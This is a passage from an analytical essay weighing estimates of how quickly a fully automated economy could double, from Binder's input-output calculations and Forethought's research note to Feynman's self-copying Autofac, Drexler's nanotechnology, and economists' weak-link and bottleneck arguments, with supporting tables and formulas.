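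Binder therefore combined input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and had a computer pick the cheapest recipe for each good. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare across the decades. Choosing an old recipe also means using the suppliers of that time, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 comes with the builders and law firms of 1972. The computer mostly picks the oldest recipes for heavy industrial goods and those of 1987 for machinery.

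| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what serves only human workers | 0.88 | 9 to 10 months |
| Also with better-run plants, less durable capital and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, without what serves only human workers | 1.12 | 7 to 8 months |
| Old recipes for all 97 sectors, with better-run plants and less durable capital as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4 to 5 months |

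Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower half of the range has much better support. The 1.12 in the table comes from comparing goods in tonnes and kilowatt-hours and depends on little beyond the disappearance of offices and payrolls, while the figures near 2 depend on several uncertain gains combined. Binder also did not redo the adjustments for depletion, so a clean energy supply could cancel part of the improvement. The estimate still assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvested half, the doubling time would be about eight to sixteen months.

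### Several years to get up to speed

Today's economy could not start growing at any of these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few of the things that make other things. Binder first estimates the delay with a simple formula. Suppose investors put a fraction f of the ordinary economy's yearly output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. If this sector needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output catches up with that of the ordinary economy after

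T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

years. The investment share f is inside a logarithm, so it matters surprisingly little. The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on new physical capital, and if all of that went into the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1% of GDP it would still double in about twelve.

A fuller model tracks 71 industries separately. A planner decides where to invest, nobody's consumption falls below its present level, and no industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large, which leaves less spare output to redirect, and because new power plants take a lot of capital. Every other industry uses electricity,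 so it is a reasonable measure of the size of the whole economy.

With plants in emergency operation and no construction delays, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. After that, the mix of industries is close to ideal and growth approaches the von Neumann rate. Saving more than about 70% of output would not speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can only expand so fast. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save at most a few months, because most are in use and much of the surplus is housing.

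The model assumes that full automation is already in place and that investors act immediately, which makes its growth too fast. But it also starts from the present economy, which has the opposite effect, because a lot of investment would probably have shifted toward automation by the time machines could do every industrial job.

This build-up is similar to the first three years of the transition that Hanson describes in IEEE Spectrum. After that, Hanson expects growth to keep accelerating, while in Binder's model it levels off unless technology improves.

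Everything here depends on full automation, and the tables cannot show whether that will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the usual forecast of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen. Binder allows that this prediction may be right, but considers it "a claim about technology rather than economics". Economists who expect bottlenecks would not accept that distinction.

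### Two rougher estimates of a year

A year before Binder's series, Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure with a much simpler analysis. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, gives two estimates of how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct them.

One estimate compares the value that factories add each year with the physical capital they use. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. About half of the cost of production is human labour, which robots would have to replace at some cost, and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories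 could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

The calculation is close to a one-line version of Binder's, but it counts only the capital inside manufacturing, a fault the input-output tables are meant to correct. The power plants that supply the factories also have to multiply, and they need far more capital per dollar of output. The starting figure of two years also casts doubt on Hanson's "few weeks to a few months" as a description of factories in general.

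Their other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will keep making robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the number of factories has to double too, and the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one or two years for this reason, and because nobody can build a new factory in a few weeks. They then shorten it to about a year or less, arguing that AI would remove the human mental work that may account for half of a robot's cost. They give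 this method less weight than the other.

Binder's own robots cost less and replace better-paid workers, so each one pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy that contains them still takes ten months or more to double. A quick payback means robots are a very good investment while there are still expensive human workers to replace. Once robots have replaced them, growth depends on how long it takes to reproduce the steel mills, buildings and power stations.

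The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital, and both calculations use data from the same government bureau. Davidson and Hadshar are also less sure of a one-year doubling time than their two estimates suggest. The main text of the note gives the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

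### The distance from a year to two weeks

Doubling every two weeks requires a growth rate of about 18 a year. That is 23 times Binder's central rate for 2017 methods, and 9 to 18 times the rates of 1 to 2 a year that Binder gets from the best known methods of any period. Hanson's shortest doubling time, 1.3 weeks, requires a rate of about 28 a year.

Running the machines for more hours cannot close a gap of this size. With free labour and every plant working every hour of the week, the rate for 2017 methods is 1.38. Cheaper robots can't close it either, because that calculation already treats labour as free. Making new capital would have to take much less existing capital. In the example with mills and machine shops, each new machine needed a full year of one machine's time, counting the steel. For the economy to double every two weeks, that would have to fall to about 20 days, and in a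 real economy the same would have to hold for buildings, mines and power stations.

Binder doubts that any existing or historical method could push the rate much above 2. Going further takes machines that nobody has built yet. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins to consider them by looking at how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it.

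## The case for doubling in weeks: faster, smaller and simpler replicators

People have proposed cutting the doubling time from a year to two weeks with machine workers, learning by doing, replicators modelled on living things, smaller machines and atom-by-atom manufacturing. Most of these proposals give a doubling time of weeks or less, but usually for something smaller than an economy.

### Workers that cost what computers cost

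Hanson expects the next growth mode to come from machine intelligence, most likely through whole brain emulation: scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. He argues in IEEE Spectrum that no narrower invention would be enough. Mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them barely raises total output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect nearly everything.

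He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Machine workers take much less time to make than human workers do to raise and train, which he thinks could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. Computer prices have long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of adding a worker falls at that faster rate. And as the economy speeds up, more people use and develop computers, so computers also improve faster.

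The article gives a number only for the first reason, and quadrupling the growth rate would shorten a 15-year doubling time only to just under four years. Hanson derives his "week to a month" from the past transitions, not from this mechanism.

An earlier paper contains a formal model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard growth model in which output depends on technology, human labour, computers and all other capital. Once machine workers become worth making, they do the same work as people but cost what computers cost. The steady growth rate is

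g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology, h is the growth of the human workforce, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With technology improving by 1% a year, the workforce growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years.

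When machines can do every job, the weight on human labour moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The top of the fraction rises from 0.021 to 0.104, because the workforce, which used to get cheaper slowly if at all, now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because the economy can now produce more of its own inputs. Growth rises to 45% a year.

| Version of the model | Doubling time |
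|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines do every job | 18 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a fifth of labour's weight | 27 months |
| Machines do every job, and every input has 20% more weight | under 6 months |
| Technology improves with experience, and machines take over 3.6% of labour's weight | 13 months |
| The same, but machines take over 4% | no steady rate, growth keeps accelerating |

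None of the steady cases gives a doubling time of weeks, though the formula can produce one if its denominator is close to zero. Raising the weights by 29% instead of 20% gives a doubling time of two weeks, but raising them by 30% makes the denominator zero and leaves no steady rate. Nobody knows the weights that precisely. The model also assumes that new capital of every kind appears instantly. That matters less when output doubles every 18 months, but if output doubled every two weeks, it would double thirteen times during the construction of a factory that takes six months to build.

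In the version with learning from experience, the growth rate rises toward infinity, so the doubling time eventually falls to two weeks and then keeps falling. This version also seems too sensitive to automation, since computers have taken over a good deal of office work since Hanson wrote the paper and world growth has not taken off.

Hanson defended his model's 18-month figure partly by citing an early version of his own extrapolation, whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. A later version of the extrapolation predicted doubling every week or two, but nothing in the model justified shortening the 18-month figure to match.

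Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of brain emulations, suggests an economic doubling time of about a month, or even less. Growth there comes mainly from adding emulations and less from innovation. Copying a trained mind takes almost no time, so the population can grow as fast as factories can make computers and builders can supply them with power, cooling and space.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book's argument for Econlib (2016), replied that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. A reader defended the monthly figure, arguing that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that all of these could plausibly double every month. That last claim needs support, because instant copying solves only the shortage of workers, and the estimates of about a year already assume there is no such shortage.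 Machine workers can explain why the doubling time might fall from two decades to about a year, but a further fall to weeks depends on how fast the hardware, power stations and buildings can multiply.

### Learning by doing

Davidson and Hadshar think the early doublings would make later ones faster. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to produce, the same capital can make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate doubles.

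The Forethought note collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy and farming, 3 for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. The only estimate for robots is 1, from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not provide the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

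Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock:

| Doublings so far | Years elapsed | Size of the stock | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 6 | 4.5 | 64 | 3 months |
| 9 | 5.3 | 512 | 6.5 weeks |
| 12 | 5.6 | 4,096 | 3.3 weeks |
| 15 | 5.8 | 32,768 | 1.6 weeks |

If the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the stock, the economy reaches a doubling time of 1.6 weeks in just under two years, having grown 32-fold. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings of the stock, getting there takes almost ten years and about 34 million-fold growth. A slower start stretches all these times in proportion, so if the first doubling takes three years instead of one, the sequence in the table takes 17 years.

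These assumptions therefore imply that the doubling time will fall to weeks quite soon, but they also imply that it will fall below any shorter time. Each stage takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of stages fits into six years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the learning has to stop at some point. The argument works only if the learning continues until the doubling time reaches weeks.

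One reason for doubt is that these learning curves track cost, and a machine can get cheaper without taking less capital to make. In Binder's historical tables, American industry's von Neumann growth rate falls after 1947 because firms learned mainly to save labour. Cheap robots would give firms a strong reason to save capital instead, but nobody has measured how fast industries learn to do that.

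The figures of 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips come from a study that measured cumulative spending on research instead of the number of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that applying them to robots assumes that cumulative spending on robot research doubles each time the number of robots does. That seems reasonable while a doubling takes a year. But if a doubling takes two weeks, the factories have to double about four times before anyone learns the result of a two-month durability test.

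The size of the starting stock also matters. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. That leaves room for a billion-fold increase, or 30 doublings. Depending on the learning rate, the doubling time at the end would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No factory can double in less than a second, so at least the fastest curve must break down before then.

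Steel mills, buildings and power stations have much less room to grow, because the world already has so many. The note estimates that world energy use could grow between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, which is only 10 to 13 doublings. If the economy starts with a one-year doubling time, and that time halves with every three doublings, it falls to between two and a half and five weeks before growth reaches this limit. If each halving takes five doublings, it falls only to between eight and thirteen weeks. By this estimate, a doubling time of a week or two requires learning faster than the economy-wide average. Davidson and Hadshar warn that any type of capital with a worse learning curve could hold back all the others.

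AI might speed up the learning by working out better designs without building so many machines first. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this, and say AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion. But Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories.

### What living things show

Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate how fast artificial replicators could ultimately become. Some bacteria double within hours. A fruit fly kept at 29°C grows from egg to adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. They roughly estimate that two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling in little more than a day. Rats take about six weeks to double, according to an Indian school biology textbook.

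Of the three examples, the faster replicators are less capable. Bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy's machines. Fruit flies have weak brains, and nobody can program them to follow arbitrary instructions. Rats are the cautious choice. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on speed, though evolution never selected for fast copying alone, and engineers might find faster designs.

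A bigger problem is that rats eat food they don't produce. Their six weeks covers producing more rats, but not the grain they eat or the fields where it grows. The six-week payback on Binder's robots is misleading for the same reason.

This objection doesn't apply to plants and algae, because they build themselves from light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. A colony of duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass every two days, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. So the laws of physics allow a replicator to copy itself from simple raw materials in much less than two weeks.

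However, Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that nothing like algae could power a real economy. Algae cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a possible way round this. Simple replicators could multiply first and build complex machines later, either by something like instinct or on instructions from an AI. If a fixed share of a fast-growing crop goes into making machines, the stock of machines eventually grows as fast as the crop. Slow construction reduces the number of machines at any given date, but not their eventual growth rate.

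The argument breaks down if the crop comes to depend on the machines. A square metre of duckweed that kept doubling every two days would match the surface area of the Earth in about 14 weeks, but it would run out of ponds and dissolved nutrients long before then. After that it could spread only as fast as machines dug new ponds and mined more phosphate, so the doubling time of the whole system would be that of the digging and mining. Organisms multiply quickly where everything they need is already within reach, whereas an economy has to keep extending its supply of inputs.

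### Building everything five times smaller

A machine shop can make almost any part of another machine shop, given steel, time and a skilled machinist. The engineer Carl Feynman proposes replacing the machinist with AI and shrinking the shop. His 2024 post on LessWrong, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a milling machine, a lathe and about a dozen other tools, all roughly a fifth of normal size. Someone would feed in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would build a copy of itself in about a month.

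Feynman starts from the time a human machinist would need to build all the machines in a full-sized shop. He takes their price, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as the machinist's labour. That gives about a year, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then makes three adjustments:

1 year × 1/5 (smaller machines) × 1/4 (no sleep or rest) × 2 (clumsier than a person) = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

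The fivefold gain comes from geometry. Suppose a lathe is a fifth of the normal size but moves its cutting tool at the normal speed. Each movement covers a fifth of the distance, so each part takes a fifth of the time. The part contains 1/125 as much metal, so the small lathe shapes 1/25 as much metal per hour as the big one. But it also weighs 1/125 as much, so it shapes five times as much metal per hour for each kilogram of its own weight. Smaller machines can therefore reproduce their own weight sooner. Feynman adds that strain, stiffness and accuracy stay the same.

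He plans to use small Autofacs for nearly all of the copying because they are the fastest. Toward the end, they would build larger Autofacs, which would build still larger ones, until the machines were big enough to make full-sized goods.

Some equipment does not shrink so well. Electric motors have to be larger relative to the other parts as a machine gets smaller. Ovens lose heat through their surface, and a small oven has more surface for each kilogram it heats. Feynman thinks these exceptions are tolerable inside the Autofac, but heat loss also sets a minimum size for a steel mill. He guesses that one batch of molten steel should be at least a cubic metre, enough to build 100 Autofacs. One such mill could supply about 15,000 of them.

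The five-week figure therefore covers the step from steel to finished machine, but not the step from ore to steel. In the earlier example of an economy with mills and machine shops, speeding up only the shops by a factor of five shortens the doubling time from nine months to a little over five. Even infinitely fast shops would shorten it only to about four months.

The Autofac also has to import its electronics and other specialised parts. Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92% of its materials by weight and lubricant another 6%. The remaining parts fit in a "starter pack" weighing about a kilogram. One commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure. They argued that steel is cheap because it is easy to make and shape, while most of the industrial effort goes into the parts in the pack.

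The starter packs are a serious problem for a forecast of exponential growth. Feynman imagines putting one Autofac on Baffin Island and having a billion three years later. That would take a billion starter packs, and because the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, half of the packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks. So the chip factories supplying them would also have to double every five weeks, even though they are not Autofacs. If packs arrived at a constant rate, the number of Autofacs would grow only linearly.

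Feynman acknowledges that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the whole economy, and he designed the Autofac to draw on that economy as little as possible. The five-week forecast may be about right for one useful machine with a steady supply of parts, but it isn't an estimate for the economy that supplies them.

No one has shown that the AI can do the machinist's job, either. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes William Bradley's 1980 proposal, made while he was consulting for NASA, for a self-replicating machine shop that people would operate by remote control. So the idea of a shop that copies itself is old, and Feynman mainly adds the automatic operator. In the comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, one reader reports that a former employer spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production. Its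 robotic machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but they still needed people. Even full automation wouldn't solve the problem of the starter packs.

### Atom by atom

The same reasoning applies to machines much smaller than a fifth of normal size. A robot arm 100 nanometres long is ten million times shorter than a one-metre arm, so if its tip moves at the same speed, it can make ten million times as many movements per second. Atomically precise manufacturing would use machinery on this scale to build objects by putting molecules exactly where the design requires them.

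The engineer Eric Drexler estimated how fast such machinery might copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagines a replicator made of about a billion atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. His more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a one-kilogram manufacturing system that makes about a kilogram of products an hour. Machines like these would take far less than two weeks to double.

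These speeds come from designs that no one has built. In 1989, IBM researchers positioned single atoms to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but that is far from a machine that places a million atoms a second and can build a copy of itself. Living cells, which assemble proteins molecule by molecule, prove that molecular machinery can replicate, but they use soft materials and work in water. In 2026, Binder still counted atomically precise manufacturing among "speculative technologies" and left it out of the main calculations.

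Even if the machines work, their speed in isolation is a poor guide to how fast an economy made of them would grow. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a small object has more surface area for its weight, so it can take in materials faster. But this helps only while the replicators are spread out. Once trillions of them pile up, the ones in the middle depend on how much fuel and raw material can get in and how fast their waste heat can get out, as in any other solid lump.

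Energy also limits how fast the economy can double. According to Binder, a nanotechnological economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country has to build batteries and cables, which keeps its doubling time in the range of weeks. Binder cannot rule out energy production doubling every several days if the economy could do everything locally.

In 2008, Hanson expected little from nanotechnology because he thought even a radical form of it would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. This argument is good while people still do most of the work, since cheap factories do not produce more nurses or lawyers. It is much weaker under full automation, when factories also make the workers. Doubling in weeks would probably require both machine workers and a new way of making things.

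Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, relied on Drexler's work when he replied to Caplan in the comments at Econlib. He asked what Caplan knew about molecular nanotechnology that Drexler did not, and which piece of infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. This is a fair challenge to someone who says that yearly doubling will never happen. It is weaker support for a forecast of doubling every two weeks, because it puts the burden of proof on the skeptic without describing a machine that could double that fast. Drexler's calculations give reason to think that replicators could be fast enough if someone built them. They don't show that anyone will, or that the mines, power supply and transport around them could grow as quickly.

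## The case that growth stays near its present range: bottlenecks, saving and rules

Economists can accept that a replicator could copy itself quickly and still expect growth of a few percent a year, because production also needs inputs that do not copy themselves. An input that grows more slowly than the rest is a bottleneck, and it holds back total output. Nearly every product needs an input like this, such as a nurse, a building permit or a plot of land.

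### Nineteen free tasks out of twenty

Suppose a product takes twenty tasks, each an hour's work for a different specialist. Twenty specialists together make one unit an hour. If machines start doing nineteen of the tasks instantly and at no cost, the remaining specialist still takes an hour over each unit, so output doesn't rise. If the other nineteen learn the last task, output can rise twenty-fold, but after that it grows only as fast as people get better at that task.

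Real producers have a little more room than this, because they can use more of what is cheap and less of what is dear. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure that room with an elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 every unit needs every task in a fixed amount, and at σ = 1 or above no task is essential. If tasks that accounted for a share s of spending become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

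(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make the economy about 1% richer, and unlimited free cognitive work would make it 19% richer. Even if 95% of what the economy produces became free, output would less than quadruple.

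This calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it assumes that people displaced by machines do nothing. A formula in the paper's appendix assumes instead that they all move to the remaining tasks. If people did all the work at first and all tasks are alike, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), and freeing 95% of tasks multiplies output by 72 instead of 3.6. The modest gains therefore depend largely on displaced workers not moving to other tasks. But even a 72-fold gain is only about six doublings, which would take about twelve weeks in an economy that doubled every two weeks.

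Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of machines moving into new tasks. More evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have grown.

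The longer record also suggests that growth will stay near its present range. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's argument, reports that American income per person grew by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the trend. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them.

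However, in all that time machines never took over the last human task in any large part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also find that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth after 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks. On this evidence, automating new tasks much faster should raise growth.

### Acemoglu's estimate and Nordhaus's tests

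The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates, a gain from AI in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024) reports that he expected AI to have a meaningful effect on about 4.6% of American tasks within a decade, and that existing studies put the productivity gain from generative AI at about 14%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.64% over the decade, or 0.06% a year.

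Multiplying the two numbers works for small improvements, but both describe the AI of 2024. Acemoglu said that helping physicians would require much more reliable models. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. Neither calculation includes machines that build more machines, so neither can rule out the growth Binder describes.

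In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, first circulated in 2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus divided the economy into information and everything else. If producers can easily replace other inputs with information (an elasticity of substitution above one), they shift towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth speeds up without limit. If they can't, cheaper information eventually stops mattering. He derived six signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, and checked them against American data.

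| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | no |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | yes, but 20% growth is about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | no |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes, but 20% growth is over a century away |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, which would reveal gains the statistics miss | no |

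Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, counts four of the six tests as rejections, though Nordhaus calls one of those ambiguous. Capital's share has since risen at close to the 0.47 percentage points a year that Nordhaus projected. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when the share reaches 80%, which at 0.4 points a year would happen around 2120.

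These tests would detect an explosion that built up over decades. They are much less useful for one that starts when machines become able to do the remaining tasks, because earlier trends might give no sign of it. Nordhaus accepts that this case is different. He points out that pilots' productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. He also thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do anything a person can.

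### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti go on to model how automation feeds on itself. Some output pays for research, research improves machines much faster than people improve, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. Everything then depends on how strong this feedback is. They give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, and x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1.

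For American business as a whole, x is 1.7% and the full model gives a Φ of 0.95, so growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, x would be 4% and Φ about 2. In the March 2026 draft, growth in that case nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones had raised the 2040 figure to 13% by May.

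The slow forecast is therefore close to the threshold for explosive growth. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3 and everything else the same, the rough formula gives a Φ of 1.3, which means growth explodes. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth settles at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. The value of x is also uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They call this "heroic" measurement, and in their January draft they named it the key weak link in their results. In that draft, growth rises to at least 5% a year in every scenario.

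None of this supports a lasting growth mode of two-week doublings. The explosive version passes through that speed, as any hyperbolic curve must, but on their simplified curve this happens only about nineteen days before output becomes infinite. That timing is not a forecast. The model does give a reason why the early part of an acceleration could be slow.

Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously economists take weak links.

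### What economists forecast

A large survey bears on which of these explanations is right. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the American economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026.

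The median person in every group, including AI company employees, expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. That is a little above official long-run projections of 1.7% and almost the same as the 2.4% growth in 2025 that the survey team cites in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). The economists' reasons included historical growth rates, slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and possible infrastructure shortages.

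In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if it is as reliable as a person and costs no more. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-run projections | 1.7% | 41 years |
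| Median in every group surveyed | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 years |
| All experts, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | 18 years |
| Jones, if every industry automates like computers (2040) | 13% | under 6 years |
| Bayesian Investor (2040) | at least 30% | 2.6 years or less |

Karger and colleagues found that different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy explain most of the disagreement among experts, and different views of how fast AI will improve explain less. This fits Coey's account better than Bayesian Investor's.

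The survey is good evidence that few experts expect doubling in a year, let alone in weeks. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under full automation, because the rapid scenario automates only "most" tasks, and in a weak-link model the remaining tasks limit output. Still, robots that can work in any factory as cheaply as people are most of what Binder's calculation needs. The economists' 3.5% and his 10 to 14 months could both be right only if GDP misses most of the physical output of such a world.

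### A machine economy beside the human one

Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for several decades, including looking after a patient with dementia through a bad night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. The main reply to the weak-link argument is Binder's point that the machine economy can expand without these services. A steel mill, for example, buys none of them.

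Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put this into equations. The stock of machines grows at a constant rate, as in the AK model, but consumer goods still need workers as well as machines:

C = (machines used)^α × (labour)^(1 − α)

With a fixed workforce, consumption grows at α times the rate of the machine stock. If α is one third and machines double every year, consumption doubles every three years. If machines and people are harder to substitute for one another than this formula assumes, consumption eventually grows only as fast as people's own productivity, however quickly the machines multiply.

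GDP could come out almost anywhere in between. In modern national accounts, an industry's contribution to GDP growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. Suppose machinery and its suppliers take 20% of spending and double every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69%. They add about 14 percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 1%, as a weak-link economist would expect after the experience with computers, the same doubling adds 0.7 points. Factories might then be covering deserts while measured growth stayed close to its 2026 rate.

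The economists' best answer is that weak links can also exist inside the machine economy. Some of the work that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep, such as rewiring a renovated building or negotiating a delicate deal, also occurs in heavy industry. If people must do one task in twenty, the economy has the twenty-fold room for growth that Binder counts on. At one doubling a year, that room lasts more than four years, and engineers could automate the remaining tasks in that time. At one doubling every two weeks, it lasts less than nine weeks. A few tasks that are hard to automate would therefore be a minor problem for Binder's forecast but would probably rule out Hanson's.

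Production also depends on land and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at under 5% of income. If resources keep a fixed 5% share and their supply cannot grow, long-run growth equals the rate of technical improvement divided by 0.05. Productivity in American business has risen by 1.2% a year since 1950. Technical improvement at that rate would allow growth of 24% a year, or doubling about every three years. Doubling every two weeks in the long run would require technical improvement at a rate of 90% a year.

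But a fixed supply of land slows growth only gradually. With a 5% resource share, each doubling of capital lowers its return by about 3%, so halving the return takes twenty doublings. Fixed land therefore rules out endless two-week doublings much more clearly than it rules out a burst of them.

### The return that savers would need

In 1998, the same year that he first extrapolated from past growth modes, Hanson also asked what explosive growth would require of investors. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, starts from an accounting identity:

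growth rate = fraction saved × return on capital

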